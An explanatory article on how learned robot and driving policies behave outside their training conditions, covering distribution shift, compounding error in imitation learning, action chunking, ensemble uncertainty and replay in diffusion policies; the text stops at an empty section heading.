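# How Learned Robot and Driving Policies Behave Outside Their Training Conditions

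## What are these policies, and what counts as an unfamiliar condition?

A learned policy is a trained neural network that takes in a machine's sensor readings and outputs its next action. Engineers use these policies to control robot arms, mobile robots and cars. They train a policy on a finite set of examples, then use it in homes, warehouses or streets that never match those examples exactly.

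A robot arm that learned to pick up a white cup from one laboratory table might later be used in somebody's kitchen. At each step, its policy receives an *observation*: an image from a camera above the table, another from a camera on the wrist, the positions of the arm's joints, and the written instruction "pick up the cup". It returns an *action*, a handful of numbers such as how far to move the gripper in each direction and whether to close it. The arm moves, and the policy computes the next action from a new observation. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because each action changes the observations that follow. One complete attempt, from the arm's starting position until it lifts the cup or time runs out, is a *rollout*.

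The *success rate* is the share of rollouts that complete the task. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) define a task as a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a success function that maps the whole sequence of states and actions to 0 or 1. The success rate is the average of that function over many rollouts. A single rollout is weak evidence, because the same policy can succeed and fail from the same starting state. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) ran partly trained policies three times from each of 50 starting states on ten simulated household tasks, and about 44% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between repeats of the same starting state.

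### Learning from demonstrations and learning from reward

In *imitation learning*, a person steers the arm through the grasp many times while a computer records each observation and the matching action. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given the observations. The plain supervised form of imitation learning is called *behaviour cloning*. The objective measures only how well the network matches the demonstrators in the situations they happened to visit, not whether it lifts the cup. Many current policies predict an *action chunk*, a short sequence of actions that the robot carries out, wholly or in part, before the next prediction. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, credits large-scale learning from demonstration with the most compelling results so far in general-purpose manipulation.

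*Reinforcement learning* replaces the demonstrator with a reward. The policy attempts the grasp, a program scores the result (for example, 1 for a lifted cup and 0 otherwise), and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The training data are then mostly the policy's own attempts, including failures, and often come from a simulator, where a dropped cup does no damage. Training in a simulator exposes the policy to more tipped cups than behaviour cloning does, but in a simulated kitchen. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that real homes invariably differ from the lab or simulator where a manipulation policy was trained.

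### Three ways to build a policy on a generative model

Some demonstrators pick up a cup by the handle and others by the rim. A network trained to output a single best action under squared error tends towards the average of the two grasps, which may close the gripper on the air between the handle and the rim. A generative model learns to produce samples that resemble its training data, so it can produce a handle grasp on one occasion and a rim grasp on another. A *generative policy* is built on such a model. There are three ways to build one, and a single robot may combine them.

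The most direct is to generate the actions themselves. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, adapted a method best known from image generation. The computer starts from random numbers in the shape of an action chunk and removes noise from them in $K$ steps. One step is

$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^{k} - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^{k}, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

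Here $A_t^k$ is the chunk for time $t$ with $k$ steps still to go, $O_t$ is the latest observations, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the chunk. The computer subtracts that estimate, scaled by $\gamma$, adds a little new random noise (the last term), and rescales the result by $\alpha$. At $k=0$ the chunk is ready for the robot to execute. In the cup case, the first chunk would make the arm twitch at random, an intermediate one might move it roughly towards the handle, and the last would make it reach smoothly for the handle. A different random start might have produced a reach for the rim instead.

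Chi and colleagues trained the network by adding known noise to demonstrated action chunks and having it predict that noise from the noisy chunk and the observation. They used 100 denoising steps in training and 10 on the robot, which cut computing time to 0.1 seconds. The robot executes only part of each chunk before the policy computes a new one from fresh images.

*Flow matching* also turns noise into actions. Its network outputs a velocity at each point along the way, and the computer follows these velocities in small steps. SmolVLA, the small policy that Keller and colleagues studied, takes ten steps to produce a chunk of 50 actions, each consisting of seven numbers. A third technique converts actions into discrete symbols, or tokens, and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts text.

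The second way to build on a generative model is to start from one that already handles language and images. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) starts with the weights of a model trained on web pictures and text, and engineers continue the training with robot demonstrations. They hope the web data cover what cups look like and what people call them, so the demonstrations only need to supply the motion. For *π0.5*, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, Black, Brown and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from elsewhere, such as other robots and the web. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* that the field has largely converged on a pretrained vision-language or video model with a part that generates actions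 by flow matching.

A policy can also be based on a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will develop under a given action, such as whether a cup will tip over if the gripper closes at a certain point. A program can compare the predicted results of several candidate actions and pick the best. This is planning, and it has its own failure modes. Alternatively, a single network can output both the actions and the expected future observations. Römer and colleagues call such policies world-action models.

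### What can change between the laboratory and the kitchen

$P_{\text{train}}$ is the distribution the training data came from, and $P_{\text{test}}$ is the distribution of situations in use. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the two. Sinha and colleagues distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right response to each input stays the same, from concept shift, where the right response itself changes. A change to yellow kitchen light is a covariate shift. A cup that looks like the old one but weighs three times as much is a concept shift, because the same image now requires a firmer grip. They also describe label shift, where the frequency of each right response changes, as when engineers move a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians.

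For robots a finer division is more useful. Gao and colleagues start from a base task and classify each change by whether it alters the starting image, the instruction, or the motion that an expert would make. They arrive at 22 kinds of change. Six broader groups cover most of them, applied here to the cup:

| What changes | Example in the kitchen | Starting image | Instruction | Correct motion |
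|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | yellow light, patterned tablecloth, a camera mounted higher | changes | same | same |
| Layout | cup at the back of a higher counter | changes | same | changes |
| Instruction | "grab the mug" for "pick up the cup" | same | changes | same |
| Robot hardware | a gripper with shorter fingers | changes | same | changes |
| Physical dynamics | an identical-looking but heavier cup | same | same | changes |
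| Task | "turn the cup upside down" | same | changes | changes |

If the input changes but the correct motion stays the same, the policy only has to produce what it has already learned, but if the correct motion changes, it may need a movement that no demonstrator made. The heavier cup poses a different problem because no picture taken before the lift shows the change in weight.

A condition can also be unfamiliar when each of its parts is familiar. Keller and colleagues gave their policies the instruction from one known task in the scene from another, which didn't contain the objects the instruction named. Scores that measured the novelty of each input separately distinguished these cases from normal ones no better than chance (0.50, where 1 is perfect separation). A score computed from the policy's combined internal representation reached 1.00.

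An input that is unlike the training data is usually called *out-of-distribution* (OOD), and its opposite is *in-distribution*. Sinha and colleagues observe that OOD has no generally agreed definition, so the term means little unless researchers state how they measure the difference. Large pretrained models make this harder, because hardly anyone knows which kitchens were in the web data. In practice, experimenters take a task that the policy performs reasonably well, change something about it and call the result OOD. For example, in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) changed the sizes of blocks and the positions of the target boxes. This convention is sensible, but it shows only that the scene differs from the base task, not that it differs from everything in the model's training data.

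### Shifts from outside and shifts the policy brings about

Changes in the kitchen's lighting and counter height come from the environment, but other shifts come from the policy's own actions. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far left, it can knock the cup on its side. The policy then has to act on a wrist-camera image of a lying cup, which never appeared in the careful demonstrations. Small errors can grow in this way over a rollout. Sinha and colleagues call such shifts ego-influenced. In their example, engineers collect data on surrounding traffic while a delivery drone flies slowly and cautiously. If the drone then flies aggressively, the surrounding traffic reacts differently and the learned predictions about it become dangerously inaccurate.

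A change from outside can lead a policy to create further unfamiliar conditions through its own actions. When Keller and colleagues switched the instruction mid-rollout to that of another known task, the camera images and joint positions became somewhat less familiar over the next 50 steps. This happened because the new instruction sent the arm somewhere else, not because anyone had touched the cameras or the arm.

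### Unfamiliar is different from failing

A policy can succeed on an OOD input and fail on a familiar one. In experiments by Keller and colleagues, a score on the wrist-camera image separated pictures with mild random noise from clean ones fairly well (0.82), but the noise did not measurably reduce the policy's success. An unfamiliar tablecloth in the kitchen may matter just as little.

Policies also often fail when the starting conditions are familiar. The same policies succeeded in 79% of rollouts on unaltered versions of tasks that the demonstrations covered, so they failed in about one attempt in five. Some of those rollouts may have drifted into unfamiliar states along the way, so the figure shows only that the failures did not need an unfamiliar start. Sinha and colleagues give a general reason to expect such failures, which is that a model trained on finitely many examples can predict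 badly on rare inputs even when $P_{\text{test}} = P_{\text{train}}$. For example, a cup with its handle turned to the wall may be an ordinary sight in the laboratory but appear in only two demonstrations.

Novelty is correlated with harm. Across the changes that Keller and colleagues tried, the more detectable ones tended to reduce the success rate more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79. But among the changes that their best score detected almost perfectly, some lowered the success rate by less than 20 percentage points, while others led to complete failure. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) also caution in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* that differences in the observations need not end in failure.

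This creates a practical problem for a *runtime monitor*, a program that watches a rollout and raises an alarm. In their 2025 work on failure prediction, Römer and colleagues sorted rollouts into four groups, by whether the rollout succeeded and whether the researchers had introduced an OOD change. A useful alarm has to stay silent for successes under changed conditions and still sound for failures under normal ones. One existing method they tested measures only how far an observation lies from those of earlier successful rollouts. It correctly passed just 24% of the successful rollouts, even with alarm thresholds set from past successes (usually done with conformal prediction).

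### Epistemic uncertainty and ensembles

The denoising procedure ends in an action chunk whatever the camera shows, so a measure of doubt has to come from somewhere else. Researchers divide uncertainty about the right action into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation in the data themselves: if half the demonstrators took the handle and half the rim, further demonstrations would not settle which to take. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and a few demonstrations with, say, a glass jug would reduce it. For an observation $x$, training data $\mathcal{D}$ and network weights $\theta$ that the data only partly determine, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the standard split of the variance of the action $a$:

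$$\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x,\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\operatorname{Var}(a \mid x,\theta)\right] + \operatorname{Var}_\theta\left[\mathbb{E}(a \mid x,\theta)\right]$$

The first term is the aleatoric part, the average spread of actions within one policy. The second is the epistemic part, the spread between the average actions of different policies that all fit the data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the line between them depends partly on the model. A policy that has only cameras must treat the weight of a cup as random, but it could learn the weight once the arm has a force sensor.

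An *ensemble* gives a rough estimate of the second term. Engineers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and compare the outputs. In a made-up example, two members might place the grasp at 30 and 31 centimetres on the old table, where the demonstrations determined the answer. On an unfamiliar marble counter, they might place it at 28 and 41 centimetres because each network extrapolates differently.

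Averages are misleading when several grasps are valid, so Römer and colleagues instead compare the velocity fields of an ensemble of flow-matching policies. They follow one member's path from noise to action and add up the squared differences between the members' velocities along it, giving more weight to the later steps.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is an indirect signal, and it can fail. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced the method in its current form, reports a test that gave letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. The members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike digits. They agreed most on the letter "I", which resembles a 1, even though their training data contained no letters. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations,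 explains that an ensemble does not explicitly compare new inputs with its training inputs, so members that have converged on similar solutions can share the same error and report little uncertainty.

In robot policies, ensemble disagreement seems to reflect mostly how much data each task had. On ten simulated tasks, Keller and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between low velocity-field disagreement and task success. Counting the demonstrations for each task did at least as well, at 0.82. Within a single task, the disagreement score barely beat chance at identifying the starting states that would fail (0.55), but this was a weak test because the standard starting states differ little and the outcomes were noisy. On deliberately altered images, instructions and scenes, it did better, at 0.75. Keller and colleagues also measured distance from the training data directly, inside a single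 policy. This matched the ensemble's task-level correlation with about one minute of computing per training round instead of 44. Counting demonstrations takes even less computing, but it can't show whether a policy will work in a kitchen the robot has never entered, because the count there is always zero.

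## Why do small mistakes grow when a policy acts on its own?

A policy's own errors can lead it into states that no demonstration covers, as when a misplaced gripper knocks the cup over. Its next action is then likely to be worse and to take it further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It can happen even when nothing in the kitchen has changed, so a rollout that began in a familiar state can still fail.

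How fast the damage grows with the length of the task depends on what is assumed about the actions, the data and the imitator. Under different assumptions, theorists have proved that it can grow with the square of the length, that it need not grow at all, and that it can grow exponentially.

### A 1% error rate over 100 steps

The classic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let $T$ be the number of steps in the task (the *horizon*), and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the policy $\pi$ picks a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, in the states that the expert visits. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

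$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The policy can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, with a probability of about $\varepsilon$ at each. In the worst case, that mistake takes the robot somewhere that no demonstration covers, and it then incurs the maximum loss at every remaining step, of which there are up to $T$. The expected total loss can therefore grow in proportion to $\varepsilon T^2$.

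With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100, the same as failing at every step, so the bound is uninformative. An exact calculation for a policy that never recovers gives a lower number. The chance of 100 correct steps in a row is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so 63% of rollouts contain at least one mistake, and the average rollout contains about 37 bad steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the average would be one. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly triples the average number of bad steps, to 114.

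### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) points out that the quadratic bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the total error does grow this fast. The paper's remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), changes the training data. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let that policy act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these labelled states to the dataset, train a new policy on everything, and repeat. For the cup, this gives the network examples of what to do when the gripper is already too far left.

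The resulting bound is linear in the horizon:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the states collected over all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. With $u=5$ and a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound on the added cost is 5 plus a constant, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. But if one wrong action knocks the cup off the table, the expert can't undo it, so $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound grows quadratically again.

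Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a cloned policy did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap of new data, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles, a position missing from the expert's data.

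The drawback is that an expert must be available throughout training to say how they would have moved an arm they were not steering.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For years these results suggested that plain behaviour cloning was inherently worse than interactive methods on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of the gap came from the way theorists had analysed it. They studied the *log-loss*, which trains a policy to give the demonstrated actions a high probability and which practitioners already used widely. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

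$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is a reward, so higher is better. The learned policy is $\hat\pi$, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward possible in a rollout, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. The formula does not include the horizon.

The central step in the proof compares entire rollouts. The learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is driving. A guarantee about the expert's states therefore applies to the learner's states without becoming weaker.

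A policy with a fixed 1% error rate per step still makes at least one error in most 100-step rollouts. Foster and colleagues bounded the chance of any error in a whole rollout. More demonstrations reduce that chance at the same rate for long tasks as for short ones, so under their assumptions the error rate per step must be lower on a longer task.

The bound depends on those assumptions. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer, for example when lifting a cup earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If every step earns a reward, the bound grows linearly with the horizon. The same network must act at every step, since using a separate policy for each step brings back another factor of $T$. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the error generally shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$.

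In experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer episodes did not widen the gap between learner and expert. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on their bound for every class of policies. They still think that interaction probably helps in practice, for example when a network cannot represent the expert's policy, and that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to capture these benefits.

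### Why robot actions are harder

Both bounds depend on the learner matching the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable when the action is a button press or a word. But if a demonstrator moves the gripper 30.00 millimetres and the policy moves it 30.01, the action is excellent and still counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that even for a gently varying function of one variable, $n$ noise-free examples bring the typical error down to about $1/n$, while the learner can still miss the exact value every time. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is then 1, and the older bounds give no useful guarantee. Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding error can itself compound.

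Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the actions are. They also assumed conditions that sound favourable. The robot is *stable*, which means that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially. If $x$ and $x'$ are two runs of the same robot with commands $u$ and $u'$, then for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1,

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|$$

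This holds both when the robot plays back fixed commands (*open loop*) and when the expert steers it. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The imitator is *simple*, meaning its action depends only on the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

Even so, on some problems a simple imitator can reach a small error on the expert's states, but every simple imitator's error in use is larger by a factor of at least $1.05^T$, up to a constant and a ceiling, where $T$ is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. This holds for any training method that learns only from the demonstrations. For robots that are unstable without feedback, the worst-case factor is $2^T$, even for an imitator that remembers the whole rollout.

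A one-line system gives the flavour. It is a simplification, not the construction in the proof. Let $x(t)$ be the arm's distance from the intended path, and let

$$x(t+1) = 0.9\,x(t) + u(t)$$

The expert stays on the path, with $x=0$ and $u=0$. With $u=0$, an error of 0.001 shrinks to about 0.000005 in 50 steps. An imitator that has wrongly learned to add $u=0.3x$ makes no error on the demonstrations, because $x=0$ there. At a distance of 0.001, its action is wrong by only 0.0003. But this feedback makes the stable arm unstable, so the error grows by 20% per step and after 50 steps is $0.001 \times 1.2^{50}$, or about 9.

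### Two systems that look the same

With luck, the imitator in that example could have learned zero instead of 0.3. To show that luck is not enough, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed two systems, each with its own expert, that produce identical demonstrations of forward movement. The demonstrations contain no information about how to correct a sideways error, and the correction that works in one system makes the error worse in the other.

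Both systems are stable without any action, but the experts act on forward errors, and an imitator has to copy them. In the first system, that copied action cancels the link between forward and sideways motion that had kept sideways errors in check. The imitator can then choose only $a$, the strength of its sideways response. For one setting of the construction, each step multiplies a sideways error by $|1.5+a|$ in the first system and by $|a-0.875|$ in the second. The error shrinks in the first system only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in the second only if $a$ is between −0.125 and 1.875. No value of $a$ meets both conditions, and even the best compromise, about −0.31, makes the error grow by 19% per step in either system.

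To produce the initial sideways error, the construction includes other starting states, where the expert's action follows a curved function that no finite set of demonstrations fully determines. The imitator's small error in those states pushes the robot sideways on the first step, and the feedback then amplifies it. A learning algorithm given the robot's dynamics could avoid this amplification by considering only policies that keep that robot stable.

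### Policies and data that escape the trap

The result does not apply to an imitator that breaks any one of its conditions. A policy that executes action chunks breaks the first condition, because later actions in a chunk depend on an older state. A diffusion policy can break the condition on randomness, since the spread of its actions may differ from state to state. The result also does not cover a policy whose response changes abruptly with the state.

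A smaller example from Simchowitz and colleagues shows why this helps. Suppose each step multiplies the error by either $+\rho$ or $-\rho$, with $\rho>1$, and the imitator has no information about which sign is right. A smooth policy can have only one response near zero, and that response fails for one of the signs. A policy that alternates between the two corrections will apply the right one within two steps, cancel the error and stay at zero. Choosing between them by coin toss also works most of the time, because the chance that the error survives halves at every step, although the error grows very large in the few unlucky rollouts. This is a reason to use a generative policy even when the expert has only one way of doing the task, whereas the usual reason is that demonstrators use several grasps. However, Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that, for a broad class of smooth random policies,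 rare, large failures can still make the error in use shrink more slowly than the training error as data accumulate.

Spread-out demonstrations remove the ambiguity in the data. If the expert's states are spread smoothly around the usual path, including sideways errors, the imitator can learn the right correction. The error of plain behaviour cloning then grows only linearly with the horizon, even if the robot is unstable without feedback.

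In simulations of the hard stable system, errors compounded strongly under plain behaviour cloning. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better, and diffusion policies that executed chunks of 4 or 8 actions did better still, with no exponential growth in error. As the cloned policy trained, its error in use rose while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, so the held-out error, which is the usual check on training, would have been misleading. Random actions, and no actions at all, eventually beat every learned policy. This would not be expected in an ordinary task such as picking up a cup, but the system was designed to make imitation fail.

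### Guarantees for chunking and for added noise

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved guarantees for two of these ways to limit compounding error. The first applies when a robot that is stable in open loop executes its actions in chunks. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system.

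Suppose the imitator in the toy system measures $x$ once and wrongly predicts that the error will shrink by a fifth at each step. It then applies pushes of $0.3x$, $0.24x$, $0.192x$ and so on without measuring again. The true error grows by about 40% over the first four steps. After that the pushes fade, the arm's own stability takes over, and by step 25 the error is 28% of its original size. Two of these 25-step chunks in a row reduce an error of 0.001 to about 0.00008, whereas feedback at every step had increased it to 9. Chunks of ten steps or fewer would end with a larger error than they started with, which is why the guarantee needs a minimum length.

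Robot arms are often close to stable in open loop, meaning without new corrections from the policy, because the policy only chooses target positions for the gripper and a fast conventional controller moves the arm to them. Zhang and colleagues tested chunking, in which a policy executes several predicted actions between observations. They used Tool Hang, a simulated precision task from the robomimic benchmark, with 100 demonstrations from a trained expert, and varied the number of actions predicted and the number executed separately. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly raised the success rate, while prediction length had a smaller and less lasting effect. Naive chunking performed very badly on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is not stable in open loop.

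The second guarantee covers such unstable robots if their dynamics are smooth and the expert can keep them under control. While the expert demonstrates, a computer adds a small random push to each executed action, but the dataset records the action the expert intended. The data therefore include cases where the arm is slightly off course, paired with the right correction. If half the demonstrations contain these pushes and half don't, the bound on the error grows linearly with the horizon. Random noise is enough because it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the data contain the most examples of those directions.

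The effect of adding noise to demonstrations depends on how it is done. On HalfCheetah, recording the noisy action as the label was catastrophic at a noise level where correct labels improved performance. Using only noisy demonstrations can also leave a lasting offset, because the noise shifts the average path. When done properly, a single round of noisy collection matched DAgger and a related method, DART, on HalfCheetah, although both collect data over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, the multi-round methods sometimes did worse, partly because the half-trained policy's own attempts were poor. Zhang and colleagues caution that equal noise in all directions may not suit highly dexterous robots.

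### Do robot tasks meet the stability assumption?

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At each of thousands of states, Goyal changed one action by the size of the policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. A state counted as stable if, according to the fitted trend, the gap clearly halved over the measurement window, and as unstable if it clearly doubled.

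Over 24 steps, at most 5.5% of states were stable on any task, between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest were in between. Over the first 8 steps alone, 40% to 85% were unstable. Small errors typically grew quickly at first, then levelled off without shrinking back. Among the four robomimic tasks, growth was strongest on Tool Hang, where the median trend over 24 steps was growth by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 1.2 for placing a can.

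These measurements fit neither theory neatly. Errors rarely shrank steadily, as the chunking guarantee assumes, but they also rarely grew exponentially without limit. Usually they left a lasting offset, which may be harmless in mid-air but make the robot fail when it tries to grasp an object. Goyal followed only single errors, so the experiment doesn't show how a series of them adds up.

Replanning after every action did not fix the problem either. The gap clearly shrank at only 3 to 88 states per task, and did not clearly shrink at hundreds of others. This is to be expected from behaviour cloning, which offers few examples of recovery. Goyal concludes that engineers should train recovery explicitly, on disturbed states. Other methods leave the trained policy unchanged and correct its behaviour at run time.

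### What chunking costs

If the stability is mostly missing, chunking must help for other reasons too. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues compared chunking with a *delayed* policy in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026). A delayed policy computes a new action at every step, but from an observation several steps old. The table gives success rates in per cent. LIBERO and robomimic are simulated benchmarks with human demonstrations, and the last column is for a policy that picks the age of its observation at random at each step.

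| Benchmark | Newest observation, one action | Action chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| LIBERO-10 (10 tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

The delayed policy recovers most of the benefit on LIBERO without committing to actions in advance. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to the older observation, which contains fewer accumulated errors and so looks more like the training data. They proved that, for smooth, deterministic dynamics, a policy using the newest state can lose reward in proportion to $2^T\varepsilon$ in the worst case. With chunks or delays of $k$ steps, the loss is at most of order $(k+1)^{T/k}\varepsilon$. For $T=100$ and $k=50$, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ falls from about $10^{30}$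 to about 2,600.

Old observations also help with pauses. Demonstrators who opened a drawer tended to wait for several steps after reaching the handle. A policy that receives only the current image has no record of how long it has paused, so at each step it may move off too early. A chunk or a long enough delay can reproduce the whole pause. On the harder robomimic tasks, a single fixed delay did not give the full benefit of chunks. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to training the network to predict the same action from observations of many ages, which works somewhat like an ensemble.

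Zhang and colleagues credit the uninterrupted execution of a chunk, while Lazzati and colleagues credit the old observation. On either account, ignoring the newest image protects the policy from its own errors but also slows its reactions. At ten actions per second, a robot that executes 20 actions per chunk goes two seconds without using its cameras. If somebody moves the cup during that time, the gripper closes where the cup used to be, much as if the policy were replaying a memorised motion. A delayed policy has a similar lag at every step. Zhang and colleagues found little theoretical benefit in chunks beyond the minimum length, which argues for keeping them short, though even a short chunk makes the policy slower to notice outside changes.

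## What does a generative policy do when it sees something unfamiliar?

A diffusion policy still moves the robot in an unfamiliar scene, often in a way that resembles one of the demonstrations, whether or not that movement is suitable. For example, the arm may reach smoothly for a spot where there is no cup. Researchers disagree about how literally these policies copy their training data, and about how much they copy when trained on larger datasets.

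### Thirty cups, a cat and a dog

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup using images from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They left a square in the middle of the workspace empty and recorded one demonstration at each of 30 evenly spaced cup positions, so differences between demonstrators' grasps could not affect the result. The policy reproduced the demonstrations when the cup stood at the training positions. The researchers then tried four kinds of change.

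| Change | What a policy that generalises should do |
|---|---|
| Cup placed between training positions | Blend the neighbouring movements |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Blend movements, with more errors near the middle |
| Cup moved gradually out of the fixed camera's view | Get steadily worse |
| New objects, different shadows, or a picture of a cat or dog instead of the fixed camera's image | Get worse as the distraction grows, and move erratically for the cat and dog |

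In every test, the policy almost exactly replayed one of the training action sequences. For example, when the cup was between training positions, the policy followed the movement for one of the nearest positions instead of a mixture of movements.

He and colleagues measured the copying with a similarity score:

$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau,\tau_1)}{d(\tau_1,\tau_2)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the new action sequence, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the closest and second-closest training sequences, and $d$ is the average distance between matching points. An exact replay of a training sequence scores 1, and a sequence halfway between the two closest scores 0.5. If the new sequence is 2 millimetres from the closest training sequence, and the two training sequences are 40 millimetres apart, the score is 0.95. The policy's scores stayed close to 1 with and without distractors.

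A robot that perfectly replays the wrong demonstration also scores 1, so the score doesn't measure success. In the distractor tests, the cup stayed at a training position, and the policy replayed the right demonstration in five of seven scenes and a wrong one in the other two. Under distraction, it tended to replay the same one or two demonstrations. The picture of the cat and dog replaced only the fixed camera's image, and the policy still had the wrist camera's image, so that test is less extreme than it sounds.

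### Why little data leads to replay

A typical diffusion policy has over 100 million parameters and learns from 50 to 200 demonstrations, while image generators of similar size learn from billions of images. A toy experiment by He and colleagues illustrated the difference by training generators to produce points on the outline of a star. A network with about 9.5 million parameters, trained on 20 points, produced only points that coincided with those 20. Trained on 100,000 points, it drew the whole star. A network with 146 parameters produced erratic points from the small dataset and simplified the star to a hexagon from the large one. On other shapes, however, the large network filled short gaps between neighbouring training points even when it had few of them.

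The mathematics of denoising points the same way. For a finite dataset, the usual training objective has an exact best solution, and that solution can only reproduce training samples. Leaving the camera images aside, suppose the dataset contains action sequences $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and training adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$. The best estimate of the clean sequence behind a noisy one, $x$, is then

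$$\hat a(x,\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|x-a_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

This estimate is an average of the demonstrations, weighted towards those near the noisy value $x$. Suppose two demonstrations put the gripper at 30 and 40 centimetres, and the noisy value is 33. With noise of 5 centimetres, the estimate is about 33.1. With noise of 1 centimetre, it is 30.0, because the nearer demonstration gets almost all the weight. As denoising reduces the noise, the output settles on one demonstration, and in a real policy the camera images also affect which one. A network with plenty of capacity and few examples can come close to computing this average. With much more data, it can no longer store every demonstration separately and has to capture what they have in common.

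Fluent motion doesn't show that a policy understands what it sees. Every training target was a competent human movement, so every denoising step moves the action chunk towards such a movement. No training example pairs a strange image with staying still. A reach is smooth because the demonstrations were, so an observer can't tell from its smoothness whether the policy has located the cup.

Replay seems to be necessary for good performance on such small datasets. Engineers often stop training when the error on held-out data starts to rise, because further training usually overfits. He et al. tried this with a third of their data held out. The held-out error was lowest at around step 650, but the policy still could not accurately reproduce even its training actions then, and it became useful only after it had overfit.

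### Replacing the policy with a lookup table

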